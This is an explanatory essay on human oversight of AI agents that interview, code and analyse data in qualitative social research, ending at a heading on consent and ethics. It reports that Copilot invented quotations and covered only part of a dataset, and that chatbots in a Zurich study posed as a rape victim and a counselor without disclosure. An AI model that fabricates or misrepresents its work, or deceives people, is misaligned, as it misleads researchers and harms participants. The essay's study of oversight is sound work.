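# Human oversight of AI agents in qualitative social research

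## Qualitative research, AI agents and the meaning of oversight

Qualitative social research studies how people understand their lives and act on that understanding. It relies mostly on words from interviews, observation and documents, and the listening, reading and interpreting have long been done mainly by people. AI agents now do parts of this work. An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task over several steps and chooses some of those steps based on earlier results. Agents conduct research interviews, transcribe and translate them, label passages in the transcripts and propose findings. Human oversight of these agents means the arrangements by which named people set an agent's limits, watch its work, correct or stop it, and answer for the result.

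### What qualitative research is for

A survey can count the home-care workers who go to work ill, but it is less suited to explaining why someone with paid sick leave goes in anyway. Qualitative researchers ask why people interpret an experience as they do, and how institutions and culture shape that interpretation (Salgado, Kendall and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs in Qualitative Research*). They usually aim to describe one setting closely enough for a reader to judge whether the findings might transfer to another, rather than to generalize statistically.

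There is little agreement on how to define qualitative research. Aspers and Corte (2019), in *What is Qualitative in Qualitative Research*, reviewed 89 texts that use or try to define the term and concluded that the core of the work is getting close to a phenomenon and drawing new distinctions that improve understanding of it. Their model case is the sociologist Howard Becker's study of how a person becomes a marijuana user. Becker, who played music, conducted fifty interviews, half of them with musicians, and also observed and took part. He found that users first learn to smoke so that the drug has an effect, then to recognize the effect and connect it with the drug, and finally to enjoy it. No questionnaire could have counted people at each stage beforehand, because the stages did not exist as categories until Becker's research produced them. When the result of a study is a new distinction,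 anyone overseeing an agent has no existing correct answer against which to check its work.

### From interview guide to theme

*Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted* (Beltoft and Galke, 2025) divides the typical qualitative research process into data collection, transcription and interpretive analysis. An invented example shows what happens at each stage.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how home-care workers decide whether to work when they are ill. She writes an interview guide, which lists the topics and main questions for a semi-structured interview, where the interviewer can change the wording and order to suit the conversation. Following the guide, the interviewer asks a participant, Marta, to describe the last time she woke up ill on a working day. Marta replies that she rang the office and that her manager was "very good about it." This is vague, so the interviewer uses a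 probe, a follow-up question meant to draw out more detail, an example or a clarification, and asks what the manager did. Marta laughs and says the manager told her to take all the time she needed, and then the new schedule came out. She had lost both her weekend shifts, which pay extra.

When this exchange is transcribed, someone has to decide whether to include the laugh. The next step is coding, which means attaching short labels, called codes, to passages to record what they are about or what they mean. One coder might write "supportive manager" beside Marta's first answer and "lost shifts" beside the second. Another might read the two answers together and write "sick leave at a price." If several people are to code the same way, they need a codebook, which lists the codes with definitions and rules for applying them.

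A theme is a pattern of meaning across many passages, and researchers develop it by interpretation. If other workers also describe kind words followed by less scheduled work, the researcher might propose that managers in this agency treat illness as a test of loyalty. "Managers' reactions to sickness" would be a much weaker candidate for a theme. According to *Exploring Participants’ Experiences of Digital Health Interventions With Qualitative Methods*, a heading that the researcher could have written before the analysis, straight from an interview question, is a topic summary and not yet a theme.

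In practice the stages overlap. A researcher who first hears about schedules in the fourth interview will ask about them in the fifth, and will probably return to the first three transcripts to see what she missed.

### Context and the person who interprets

The words "very good about it" do not settle whether Marta was praising her manager or being sarcastic. The standard illustration of this problem comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), which borrows it from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract the eyelids of their right eyes. One has an involuntary twitch, while the other is winking to a friend, a deliberate signal in a code they both know. A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends, and he may first rehearse the parody in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement every time. A "thin description"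 reports only that movement, while a "thick description" reports what the boy is doing, which requires knowing the code, the audience and the history of the joke.

Geertz added a real case from his field notes, a story an informant told him in 1968 about events in the Moroccan highlands in 1912. Raiders robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen, who went with a Berber sheikh to collect customary compensation in sheep. The French authorities then accused Cohen of spying, jailed him and took the sheep. The episode makes sense only to a reader who can separate the Jewish, Berber and French understandings of what happened. In *Thick Description*, the essay that opens the book, Geertz wrote that what researchers call data are really "our own constructions of other people's constructions."

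A transcript of Marta's interview has much the same limitation as the camera. To interpret her answer, a researcher needs to know what weekend shifts pay, who draws up the schedule and how care workers usually talk about managers. Some of this may be in other interviews, but some may not be in any recording, and an agent can use that part only if a person supplies it.

The interpreter's own background matters too. Reflexivity is the researcher's examination of how their position and assumptions shape the findings. Their position, also called positionality, is their relationship to the people and topic under study. A former care worker may catch Marta's sarcasm immediately, but may also hear sarcasm where there is none. Shared background does not guarantee access either. *Good, bad, different or something else?*, a review of quality standards in qualitative research, quotes an African American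 researcher who did not assume that her ethnic background would give her access to her participants, the wives of incarcerated men. She remained an outsider to them.

Reflexivity is a duty of the whole team. *Planning and conducting cross-cultural qualitative research* extends it to language assistants because reflexivity makes their part in the study more visible. It is harder to apply to an AI agent. Salgado and colleagues argue that a language model has no position in the way a researcher does, although its training data may carry cultural norms that favor some experiences over others. If that is right, the people who chose the model, wrote its instructions and accepted its output have to examine its part in the study.

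### Coding as measurement and coding as interpretation

Qualitative researchers disagree about what coding is, and the disagreement determines what would count as a mistake by an agent.

Some qualitative researchers treat coding as measurement. They settle the codebook early, have several coders apply it to the same passages, and take agreement among the coders as evidence that the codes are reliable. Often they then count the codes. Karjus (2026), in *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn*, describes this work as converting texts into fixed variables for statistical analysis. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) is a recent example, based on interviews with 72 middle-school mathematics teachers. The researchers developed their prompts on twelve transcripts and evaluated the AI coding on the other sixty, using the consensus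 of human coders as the benchmark. Karjus points out that a human consensus label is itself a product of several people's judgments, so even this benchmark is not the plain truth.

Reflexive thematic analysis, the method of the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, rests on different assumptions. In *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis*, Braun and Clarke (2024) treat the researcher's subjectivity as a resource. In their view, analysts produce themes by engaging with the material rather than finding them already in the data, so there is no single correct coding to agree on. *When Antibiotics Are Refused*, an interview study from Jordan, shows how this works in practice. A second researcher read six early transcripts and discussed them with the lead analyst, but the team did not seek consensus or calculate a measure of agreement. Instead, the analyst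 used differences between the two readings to reconsider assumptions and the boundaries of codes.

The two coders labeled Marta's answer differently. A team that treats coding as measurement would tighten the definition of "supportive manager" until both coders applied it the same way. A reflexive analyst would ask what made each reading possible, and might develop a better theme as a result. Comparing an agent's labels with human labels can therefore reveal error rates in a measurement study, but it reveals little about the quality of a reflexive one. In reflexive work, researchers dispute whether an agent should take part in the interpretation at all.

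Many studies fall between these positions. Braun and Clarke place methods such as framework analysis in a middle group, which uses a structured codebook without making coding accuracy the main test of quality. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) argues that measures of agreement are useful when several people apply an existing codebook or when the researchers intend to report numbers, but make little sense when developing the codes is itself part of the analysis. An agent's instructions also depend on whether the team gives it a codebook to apply or hopes to develop one through the analysis.

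The method a study names is a poor guide to what kind of study it is. Braun and Clarke reviewed 31 health promotion papers that cited their work and found that some claimed to follow their approach but described something else. Ethics committees and readers would do better to look at what the coders did.

### Types of agent

Most current agents use a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from a large body of text and produces text in response to an instruction, called a prompt. Karjus distinguishes the model from the system around it. That system may be a fixed pipeline, which sends each passage through the same operations in the same order, or an agentic system, in which the model's output determines what happens next.

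An interviewing agent asks a participant questions and chooses follow-ups based on the answers. These agents differ mainly in how much they may decide. In the most limited kind, the researcher writes the main questions and a chatbot generates only the follow-ups, or probes. Beltoft and Galke describe one such system, Interviewbot, as leaving topic depth and ethical boundaries to the researcher. Such a chatbot could ask Marta what she meant by "very good", but it could not change the subject from illness to her pay.

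SparkMe, an interviewing agent that Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) use as their example in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, has more freedom. In their proposed division of labor for a social survey, researchers define the purpose and the initial questions, while the agent may reword questions and ask relevant follow-ups within approved bounds. An interviewer given only a research aim and a time limit would have even more freedom. It would choose topics, order and wording as it went along, so two participants might have quite different interviews. Wu and colleagues warn that even the bounded agent becomes part of the measuring instrument, because a reworded question can carry a hidden assumption. They advise researchers to record the questions each participant received and compare them with the version that the ethics board approved.

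An analysis agent codes transcripts or proposes themes over several steps with little or no prompting in between. It may work through all the texts in a study. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found only one earlier study in software engineering that used a coding agent (a system built for programming) for qualitative analysis. In that study, Baltes and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a collection of web posts in which developers complained about low-quality AI output. The agent helped develop the codebook and then applied it.

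The move from single prompts to agents changes what a researcher sees. A researcher who pastes Marta's answer into a chat window and asks for a code can read the code beside the passage. An agent analysing sixty transcripts might draft a codebook, code half the material, merge the code "sick leave at a price" into "supportive manager," recode everything and deliver a summary. The merger could change the finding, yet it would be one step among hundreds. Baltes and colleagues published eleven versions of their codebook and the exact prompt for applying it, but did not document how each version developed into the next. However, *Research with AI Agents* (2026) states that complex agentic systems record reasoning steps and tool calls too extensive for people to review.

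### Three forms of oversight

Researchers often describe oversight as keeping a "human in the loop." The phrase covers too much. A person who approves a plan cannot catch a small error in its execution, and a person who sees every action may miss the one that matters, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. It is more useful to ask when the person acts. Someone may approve each step before the agent takes it, monitor the agent at work with the power to intervene, or review the results afterwards. For any of these to mean something, Wu and colleagues argue, the overseer must have competence, time, information and authority. In a study like the one on home-care workers, the demands differ considerably:

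| Form of oversight | Knowledge | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | Enough understanding of the study to judge a question, code or plan before its effects are visible | Someone available whenever the agent pauses; in a live interview, within seconds | To refuse or change the step |
| Monitoring | What a normal interview or coding run looks like, and which signs call for a halt | Continuous attention, which grows with the number of interviews running at once | To pause or end the run immediately |
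| Reviewing afterwards | The method and the source material, well enough to notice a plausible but wrong reading | Hours with transcripts, recordings and the agent's log | To discard or redo the work and to hold back publication |

Step-by-step approval gives people the most control, but it is the first form of oversight to become impractical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers it impossible for people to approve every action in long chains, and recommends human decisions at set points according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies this idea to quantitative social science, with people deciding at three gates: the research question, the strategy for identifying causes, and publication. A qualitative team might require human approval of the interview guide, the codebook and the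 final themes.

There is some evidence that people do not keep up monitoring, even though it sounds like a reasonable compromise. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about the coding agents they used at work. The developers rarely watched an agent in real time and relied mostly on later review. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers had split the work into small tasks that finished quickly. The result transfers only loosely to qualitative interviewing, because it concerns software development and 12 of the 17 developers worked for one company. When an agent went off course, a developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again, which an interviewer cannot do once the participant has heard the question.

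Review afterwards suits coding better, since a team can always recode a transcript, but a wrong result may look ordinary. Some of the developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors. If an agent files Marta under "supportive manager," a reviewer who sees only a table of codes has no reason to object. To notice the error, the reviewer would have to go back to the interview and know something about weekend shifts.

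Of the requirements for oversight, authority is the easiest for institutions to grant on paper and withhold in practice. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites Fink's warning, in a legal analysis, that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. A research assistant is in that position if they must watch twenty interviews at once and need the lead investigator's permission to stop any of them.

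## Deciding what an agent may do

A research team's most important decision about oversight is which tasks to give an agent, and it comes before the agent reads any transcripts. Some qualitative researchers think agents should be given no tasks in interpretive work. Others would hand over a good deal, as the AI company Anthropic has done with tens of thousands of interviews. The two groups disagree partly about what AI can do, but more about what a method requires of the person who uses it.

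### What the open letter rejects

The best-known refusal is *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research*, an open letter in the journal *Qualitative Inquiry*. Jowsey, Braun, Clarke and two colleagues (2025) present it as the position of 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries.

The letter makes three arguments against generative AI, which includes large language models: it cannot make meaning; reflexive research is a human practice that needs a subjective, positioned researcher; and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content out of it. The signatories regard the harm as an ethical objection more than a methodological one, but "warn against ignoring these complex negative impacts of our choices on others" (quoted in Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*).

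The letter's abstract refers to "analytic approaches such as reflexive thematic analysis." Within those approaches, the refusal applies to every phase of analysis, explicitly including initial coding. On that wording, the letter does not cover a team that applies a settled codebook and counts the results. It also does not clearly cover interviewing or transcription, which come before analysis.

One sentence in the letter suggests a broader reading. De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, quotes the letter as stating that "Qualitative research should remain a distinctly human practice," and takes this as a claim about the whole field. A reader commenting on another reply, Goh's *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (2026), objected that the letter nowhere tells researchers to avoid AI in qualitative research generally. The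 letter's title and abstract favor this narrower reading, so an ethics committee should not treat the letter as a judgment on a codebook study. But a team that cites Braun and Clarke for its method and gives the first round of coding to an agent should explain that choice to its readers.

### Whether the analyst has to understand

The signatories' argument from meaning is roughly that a language model has no part in reflexive analysis, because such analysis consists of making meaning, and the model predicts text from statistical patterns without understanding the world or the language it produces.

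De Paoli considers this the wrong question and proposes asking instead whether an artificial system can carry out an analysis whose results come close enough to a human analyst's. By "system" he means the researcher and the model together. He is following the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of how they behave.

He also disputes the evidence. In a separate experiment, Jowsey and other collaborators had given Microsoft's Copilot chatbot five open datasets and compared its output with the published analyses. De Paoli took one of the five, a British study of parents with traits of borderline personality disorder, based on 12 parents and 21 practitioners. In September 2024 Copilot had produced eight themes for it, all about the parents, and eight quotations. It had invented seven of the quotations and altered the other. De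 Paoli blames the experiment's design, because a single complicated prompt had asked Copilot to do all the phases of thematic analysis at once, across the whole dataset.

In December 2025, De Paoli repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was no longer the latest model. He gave it one interview at a time and asked only for codes. The model then merged duplicate codes by comparing the interviews in pairs, and grouped the remaining codes into themes. This produced eight themes from 52 distinct codes for the parents, and six themes from 49 codes for the practitioners. De Paoli checked 21 of the quotations and found all of them in the transcripts, although the model had cut words from four. In the example he prints, it joined two parts of a practitioner's sentence without marking the gap. The human researchers had also tidied up that passage, in their own way.

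This is good evidence that much of Copilot's failure came from how the researchers used it, but weaker evidence that a model can do the analysis. De Paoli matched the new themes to the published ones himself, using their labels and some of the descriptions. When he asked for fourteen sub-themes, the model returned sixteen and placed one of them under two themes, which he does not mention. Many of the headings, such as "Support Systems and Community," are topic summaries rather than themes. De Paoli does not think the system did better than the original team.

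So his experiment addresses the claim about Copilot but not the letter's main argument. Closeness to a human analyst is a sensible standard for measurement, but not for reflexive work. Another of Goh's readers pointed out that the letter's argument is conceptual, not empirical.

De Paoli's complaint still has some force against the letter's conclusion. A tool can be useful without understanding meaning, as a dictionary is to a translator. To conclude that researchers may not use a model in any phase because it cannot make meaning, the signatories must also assume that every phase consists of making meaning. Braun and Clarke hold this about coding, but it is harder to maintain about searching sixty transcripts for a half-remembered remark.

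Goh, who runs a company that sells an AI platform for qualitative research, addresses this gap directly. He describes a study in which researchers used AI, in a version he does not name, to help analyze 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's group discussions. The AI agreed with expert analysts 96 percent of the time, but that figure is of little use to a reflexive researcher, and one of the disagreements is more interesting. The AI had classified a child's personal anecdote as legitimate evidence for an argument, while the experts had dismissed it. The experts then reconsidered what they counted as reasoning. Goh concludes that AI can prompt reflexivity without being reflexive itself.

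That reply addresses the argument because, on its account, the AI makes no meaning but is still useful. The evidence is thin, consisting of a couple of cases chosen by someone with a product to sell. The example also depends on the experts having formed their own reading before they saw the AI's label. If they had seen the label first, they might simply have accepted it.

### Research as a human practice

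The signatories' other methodological argument is that reflexive analysis needs a positioned researcher. It would survive even a much better model.

Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), themselves qualitative researchers, replied to the letter in *Beyond Binary Positions*. They warn that rejecting the technology entirely may close off methodological development, misunderstand what researchers already do with it and isolate the field. They call instead for critical engagement, methodological literacy and ethical responsibility. These are reasons to regret a ban, but a signatory could accept all of them and still think that the method needs a person, so they do little to resolve the disagreement.

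Two of these researchers, Nguyen-Trung and Friese, give a more direct answer in an article that Glessmer (2026) summarizes in *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)*. They argue that researchers already think with books, diagrams and colleagues, so reflexivity has never meant working in isolation, and a language model adds one more participant. This answer does engage with the argument, because it keeps the positioned researcher in place. But the comparison with colleagues is limited. Suppose a colleague hears sarcasm when Marta, the home-care worker, calls her manager "very good about it." The colleague can explain that she once worked under a manager like that, and the team can weigh her reading accordingly. A model can generate a justification for the same reading, but it has no work experience to base it on.

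Much of the disagreement is about epistemic authority, meaning who has the final say on what the material means. A study gives up what the signatories want to protect if an agent develops the themes and people only tidy them up. But when a researcher develops the interpretation and uses an agent to test it, the agent doesn't have to supply meaning or reflexivity, so both objections are much weaker. This argument is probably the best answer to the letter, because it accepts the premises and disputes only the blanket conclusion.

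The researcher's final say over the findings is also easy to claim and difficult to verify. An agent might hand the researcher thirty extracts about supportive managers that include Marta's first answer but not the one about her lost shifts. The researcher would have the final say over those extracts but could not reach the better interpretation from them. Authority over the findings depends on having read enough of the material to notice what an agent left out.

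In *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer object to treating generative AI as one thing. Many models are open, meaning that anyone can download them, and researchers can run and configure them on their own computers. The preprint lists tasks that leave interpretation with people, such as proposing alternative readings or finding negative cases, which do not fit the researcher's emerging account. It also sets conditions under the name "technological reflexivity": researchers should document their prompts, hold back some data for validation, watch for bias in the model, keep control of the interpretation and protect participants' privacy.

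The list of tasks bears directly on the letter, but the point about open models mostly does not, since an open model has no more of a life history than a closed one. That point better answers the objection that nobody can see how these models reach their results. De Paoli's leading example of this objection is *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods* (2025), a position paper which concludes that the balance of risks and benefits does not support using the technology. He responds that people board aeroplanes without understanding them. But aircraft have a long public record of inspections and accidents, and a model working on a new set of transcripts has nothing comparable. With an open model, a team can at least fix the version, rerun the analysis and keep the transcripts on site, though it still cannot find out exactly why a passage received a particular code.

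### Harm to people outside the study

The argument from wider harm has received the least attention in these replies. Goh agrees that the energy use of data centers and the conditions of data workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines deserve serious thought. He sets them aside because he thinks the letter does not ultimately rest on them, but that does not make the objection weaker. De Paoli discusses nine objections to machine analysis, but not this one. Running an open model locally may help with privacy and perhaps with energy, but people still did unpleasant work to train it.

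This argument applies more widely than the signatories apply it, since a model uses the same electricity to transcribe an interview for a codebook study as for a reflexive one. Unlike the argument from meaning, it also allows for degrees. Goh notes that the 371 classroom transcripts would have occupied two research assistants for most of an academic year, and that poorly funded teams would have to leave such material unanalyzed. For a study that large, the benefit may well justify the electricity used. A researcher who has twenty interviews and intends to read every one closely anyway has much less to gain.

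### Matching the agent to the method

Nguyen-Trung and Friese agree with the letter that AI cannot replace traditional qualitative analysis. According to Glessmer, they trace many of the disappointing results to researchers who asked for something the tool or method could not provide and then blamed the tool.

Some of their examples are instructions in chatbot prompts. One is to note recurring ideas, although the chatbot has nowhere to store notes for the next step. Another is to familiarize itself with the data, which assumes a self with a position. A third is to find four to eight themes, with no grounds given for choosing among them if there are nine. Agents that write files as they work have largely solved the storage problem. Better engineering does not help with the other two, because they are gaps in the researcher's thinking.

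Other mismatches concern the method. Qualitative researchers distinguish "small q" work, which handles qualitative data descriptively, for example by counting phrases, from "Big Q" work, which is qualitative in its assumptions as well as its data. A team may say it is doing reflexive thematic analysis and then report inter-coder agreement between an agent and a person to show that the agent works. Nguyen-Trung and Friese call this a textbook case of methodological incongruence, since the method does not assume that there is a single correct coding.

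They propose that researchers doing interpretive work converse with the material through the model instead of coding it line by line. The model retrieves passages, summaries and contrasting views, which they call the "what" of the analysis. The researcher remains responsible for the "how," the "why" and the "so what," and checks throughout whether the model has missed tensions or cases that do not fit.

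The proposal is attractive, but it assumes that the "what" can be separated from the rest. An agent asked to summarize what Marta said about her manager might report that he was supportive and that her shifts later changed. Each word would be defensible, but the summary would already have settled the question the researcher wanted to ask. According to Glessmer, the article warns that researchers who skip manual coding may not know their data well enough to judge whether it supports their conclusions, but it also treats coding as a workaround for the limits of human memory that a model makes unnecessary. These claims are in tension, though both may be true. If they are, a team that gives up coding needs another way to get to know its interviews.

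Glessmer, who has often argued against using generative AI for qualitative analysis, would accept it for finding half-remembered quotations or further passages that express a similar thought. She is much more wary of summaries, because people under time pressure can easily accept plausible text without checking it. This distinction is practical because anyone can check a retrieved quotation against the transcript in seconds.

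### How Anthropic divided the work

*What 81,000 people want from AI*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, is one of the clearest examples of a real division of labor between people and AI agents in a study. During one week in December 2025, the company invited users of its Claude chatbot to be interviewed by a version of Claude about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic counts 80,508 participants in 159 countries and 70 languages, and believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted.

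| Step | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Chose and worded the follow-ups | Set the core questions and the interviewing instructions |
| Interviews | Conducted all of them | Took part as interviewees |
| Classification | Sorted each interview by hopes, concerns, occupation and attitude to AI | Designed the categories and built the classifiers |
| Quotations | Picked out representative ones | Removed identifying details from those chosen for publication |
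| Findings | Supplied the classified material | Analyzed the de-identified responses and wrote the report |

The work was not divided as sharply as the table's columns suggest. When Anthropic (2025) tested the interviewer on 1,250 professionals, researchers wrote the general instructions, including their hypotheses, and Claude drafted the specific questions. The researchers edited the plan before any interviews began. Claude may also have helped decide which responses to include in a larger survey. *Anthropic's 81,000-User Survey Finds AI Users Chase Productivity*, published by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that Anthropic used its interviewer and Claude to filter 112,846 responses down to 80,508. If that is right, more than 32,000 responses were removed at a step that the main article does not describe.

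Nobody could have watched all these interviews as they happened. If they were spread evenly over the week, about 480 would have started every hour, day and night. Interviews in the earlier test lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and at that length roughly 80 to 120 would have been in progress at any moment. Human control therefore had to come beforehand, in the instructions, or afterwards, in the analysis. Spending five minutes on each transcript would have taken one person more than three years of full-time work, and Anthropic describes its analysts as a small team.

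That makes Claude's classifications very important, and they depended on choices that a reader could easily miss. Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 27 percent of people in answer to the question about concerns. When Anthropic looked for the same worry anywhere in the interview, as an obstacle to good decisions, the figure was 37 percent. Both figures are correct under their own definitions, and choosing a definition is part of the interpretation. The main article does not report how often Claude's labels matched human labels.

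A later analysis of the same interviews relied on Claude even more. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude inferred people's occupations, and in about half the cases their career stage, from what they happened to mention. The researchers warn that these inferences could be wrong and recommend confirming the results with surveys that ask for this information directly.

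### Data without meaning

Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, accept that Anthropic's interviewer collects qualitative data but deny that this amounts to qualitative inquiry. Their criticism concerns the interview itself, which the open letter hardly covers.

Cotter and colleagues argue that a human interviewer responds to tone and demeanor as well as words, whereas the AI carries out a series of tasks within limits that its designers have set. Someone who grew up poor may talk more freely about debt to an interviewer from a similar background, but Claude has no background or social position. It also cannot reflect on how its own choices affect what people tell it. Readers can't easily do this either because, as Cotter and colleagues point out, Anthropic did not specify the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions.

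*anthropic research subject #80,508*, a transcript that one participant saved and published, suggests that the first of these criticisms is too strong. The participant wanted to be "the conductor of the symphony," with AI playing the instruments. Claude took up the image, asked why that role mattered, and near the end returned to the participant's earlier remark about being scared of tools that need almost no input. Both the set questions and Claude's adaptation between them are easy to recognize. Comparing such interviews with those conducted by humans would require controlled studies.

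Another part of the same transcript supports the critics. When asked for any last thoughts, the participant described a period of stress and illness a couple of years earlier, when conversations with a chatbot had made things worse and left them "in a pretty bad mental space" for a few days. Claude called this "losing your sense of self," a phrase the participant had not used, and asked how designers could prevent such harm. A later analyst has to separate the participant's account from Claude's interpretation of it. Claude had therefore begun interpreting the data during the interview, and it had no position for anyone to examine.

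In the study's defense, a reader of the article by Cotter and colleagues asked how else anyone could interview 80,000 people in so many languages. That is a fair point if the research question requires so many interviews. The follow-up questions also seem to have helped. Anthropic reports that many people began by talking about productivity and turned to time with their families when Claude asked what that would make possible. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of this was due to the probing, since the question itself invites people to name a deeper purpose. *What do you want from AI?*, an essay that draws on the study's appendix, reports that 97.6 percent of participants gave a substantive answer about their hopes and 88.1 percent about their concerns. Those figures show that people were willing to answer. However, a commenter on the essay who had run large surveys inside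 software products had received intensely personal replies to plain open questions, without conversational AI.

People at Anthropic did interpret some of the material. In East Asia, 15 percent of participants mainly wanted AI to help them become financially independent, the highest share of any region. Staff who reviewed these participants' quotations found that participants often connected money with duties to their parents, which the category alone would have hidden. According to the article, the team's most common reaction was to be moved by seeing Claude improve people's lives. In a reflexive study, researchers would also examine how that reaction affected the findings, particularly when a company is interviewing its own customers about its own kind of product.

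The study is easiest to defend as a very large open-ended survey with adaptive follow-ups. Nobody expects a survey to provide a relationship between researcher and participant, so much of what Cotter and colleagues find missing would not count against it. It would still face the usual questions about measurement, because the participants were active Claude users and the interviewer asked about hopes before concerns, both of which Anthropic acknowledges. But Anthropic calls the work qualitative research on a massive scale, which opens it to the stricter standard for qualitative research.

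### When a person should decide

A person should make a decision if it meets any one of four conditions, which follow from these arguments and Anthropic's experience. An agent may still prepare for the decision by gathering passages or setting out options.

A person should make any decision that requires knowledge missing from the transcript, such as whether Marta was being sarcastic. The decision may become safe to delegate if the team writes down some of what it knows about care work and gives it to the agent. This is rarely possible in reflexive analysis, because the relevant knowledge includes the researcher's own history and reactions. That is the open letter's strongest point, and it does not depend on whether machines understand language.

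Another reason to keep a decision with people is that it could harm a participant. Examples include deciding what to ask someone who has just disclosed a breakdown, and whether a published quotation might identify the person who said it. Anthropic left the first decision to Claude and kept the second with people. At 480 interviews an hour, it had little alternative to letting Claude choose the questions, which is a reason to consider the number of simultaneous interviews before approving a study.

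An agent's omissions are harder to detect later than its invented quotations, which are serious but easy to catch by searching the transcript. In their Copilot experiment, Jowsey and colleagues found that the chatbot had drawn most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages of the data, yet the output would have looked complete to anyone who had not read the rest. Excluding interviews and merging codes carry the same risk, so a person should make these decisions or at least examine a random selection of what the agent discarded.

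Finally, some decisions need a person because someone must answer for them. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a sentence stating that 67 percent of people worldwide view AI positively, because the figure described only its interviewees. A classifier had supplied the scores, but people were responsible for the claim and had to withdraw it. A person should also decide whether to use an agent at all. If a study uses one, a named researcher should be able to explain why the study justifies the environmental and human harms that the signatories describe.

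These conditions apply to single decisions more than to whole stages of a study. Once the codebook is settled, an agent can attach the code "lost shifts" to the passage where Marta describes losing her shifts, because a second coder can quickly check the label against the passage. Merging that code into "supportive manager" is also part of coding, but a person should decide whether to do it because a mistake would be hard to spot later. As models and checking methods improve, fewer decisions will need a person because the agent lacks knowledge or its errors are hard to detect. The need for someone to protect participants and answer for the study will change much less, because it does not come only from the agent's mistakes.

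## Consent, ethics review and data protection

Before the first interview, a team has to decide what to tell participants, satisfy an ethics committee and choose where the recordings will go. A team using a human interviewer can fix a poor consent form after the first few conversations. An interviewing agent may complete hundreds of interviews before anyone on the team reads one, so an early mistake affects many more people.

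### What a participant needs to know

Marta, the home-care worker, knows roughly what to expect from a human interviewer, who will probably notice if she starts to cry and can tell her whom to call. She cannot count on an agent to do either, so the consent form has to cover both points, which researchers could once leave unsaid.

Consent should begin with telling participants that the interviewer is an AI. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), argue that people may decide whether and how to take part according to who or what is listening. Researchers at the University of Zurich made no such disclosure when they ran chatbots on Reddit that posed as, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counselor. The university's ethics committee had approved the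 study, but the people who replied had not consented to it. According to RNZ's *Research, ethics, and artificial intelligence* (2025), the study drew wide criticism and a threat of legal action.

The form should also explain the agent's limits near the top, because some participants mistake an interviewing agent for a support service. The agent may misunderstand an answer, cannot arrange help and has no influence over Marta's shifts.

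Teams can easily mislead participants about who will read their transcripts. Rothschild and colleagues include a model methods statement for an invented study with 500 hour-long AI interviews, in which researchers fully review about 10 percent. Most participants' words might reach a person only as codes and summaries, which some people would find a relief and others an insult. A consent form promising that "researchers will review your interview" would be wrong for about nine in ten participants.

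The company that supplies the model is another data protection concern. *Guidance for Human Subjects Research Using AI* (University of Colorado Colorado Springs, 2026) tells researchers who transcribe interviews with AI to disclose where and for how long they store recordings, how they protect them, and whether the recordings will be used to train future models. Brailas (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research*, also recommends that researchers name the specific tools and the stages of analysis that use them. He warns against phrases such as "specialized research software with AI capabilities," which are accurate but hide what happens to the data.

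Anthropic's help page for users of its own interviewer explains that the company stores interviews for up to five years and uses them for research and to improve its models. Staff who read an interview directly do not see the user's ID, and a safety team may review interviews flagged for breaking the usage policy. The page does not explain how to withdraw an interview, although a university ethics committee would expect it to.

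Consent materials need to explain withdrawal carefully, because a team can delete a transcript but cannot easily remove its influence from a model trained on it. The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* includes among its points for consent materials whether participants can withdraw their data once it has entered an AI system.

For the home-care study, the central passage of the form might read:

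> An AI system, not a person, will interview you about going to work when you are ill. It may misunderstand you. It cannot give advice or contact anyone for you, and it may not notice if you are upset. Nobody will be watching during the interview. You can skip any question, and you can stop at any time by saying "stop." If you would rather talk to a person, a researcher will interview you instead. [Company] runs the AI system on computers in [country]. The company will delete its copies of your recording and transcript after 30 days, and our contract forbids it to train AI on them. We will keep the transcript, without your name, for ten years. A second AI system will label what people said, and a researcher will also read your whole interview within two weeks. We will not tell your employer whether you took part. We would share what you said without your permission only if someone's life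 were in danger or the law required it. You can call [name] at [number] to ask a question or withdraw. If you withdraw before June 30, we will delete your interview and leave it out of the study. If you withdraw later, we will still delete it, but we cannot remove its influence from findings we have already written.

The team has to keep each commitment in this wording, so someone has to answer that telephone and the contract has to contain the clause about training. A form can link to more detail, but participants who read only these paragraphs should not be surprised later.

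### What the agent can record and what people must judge

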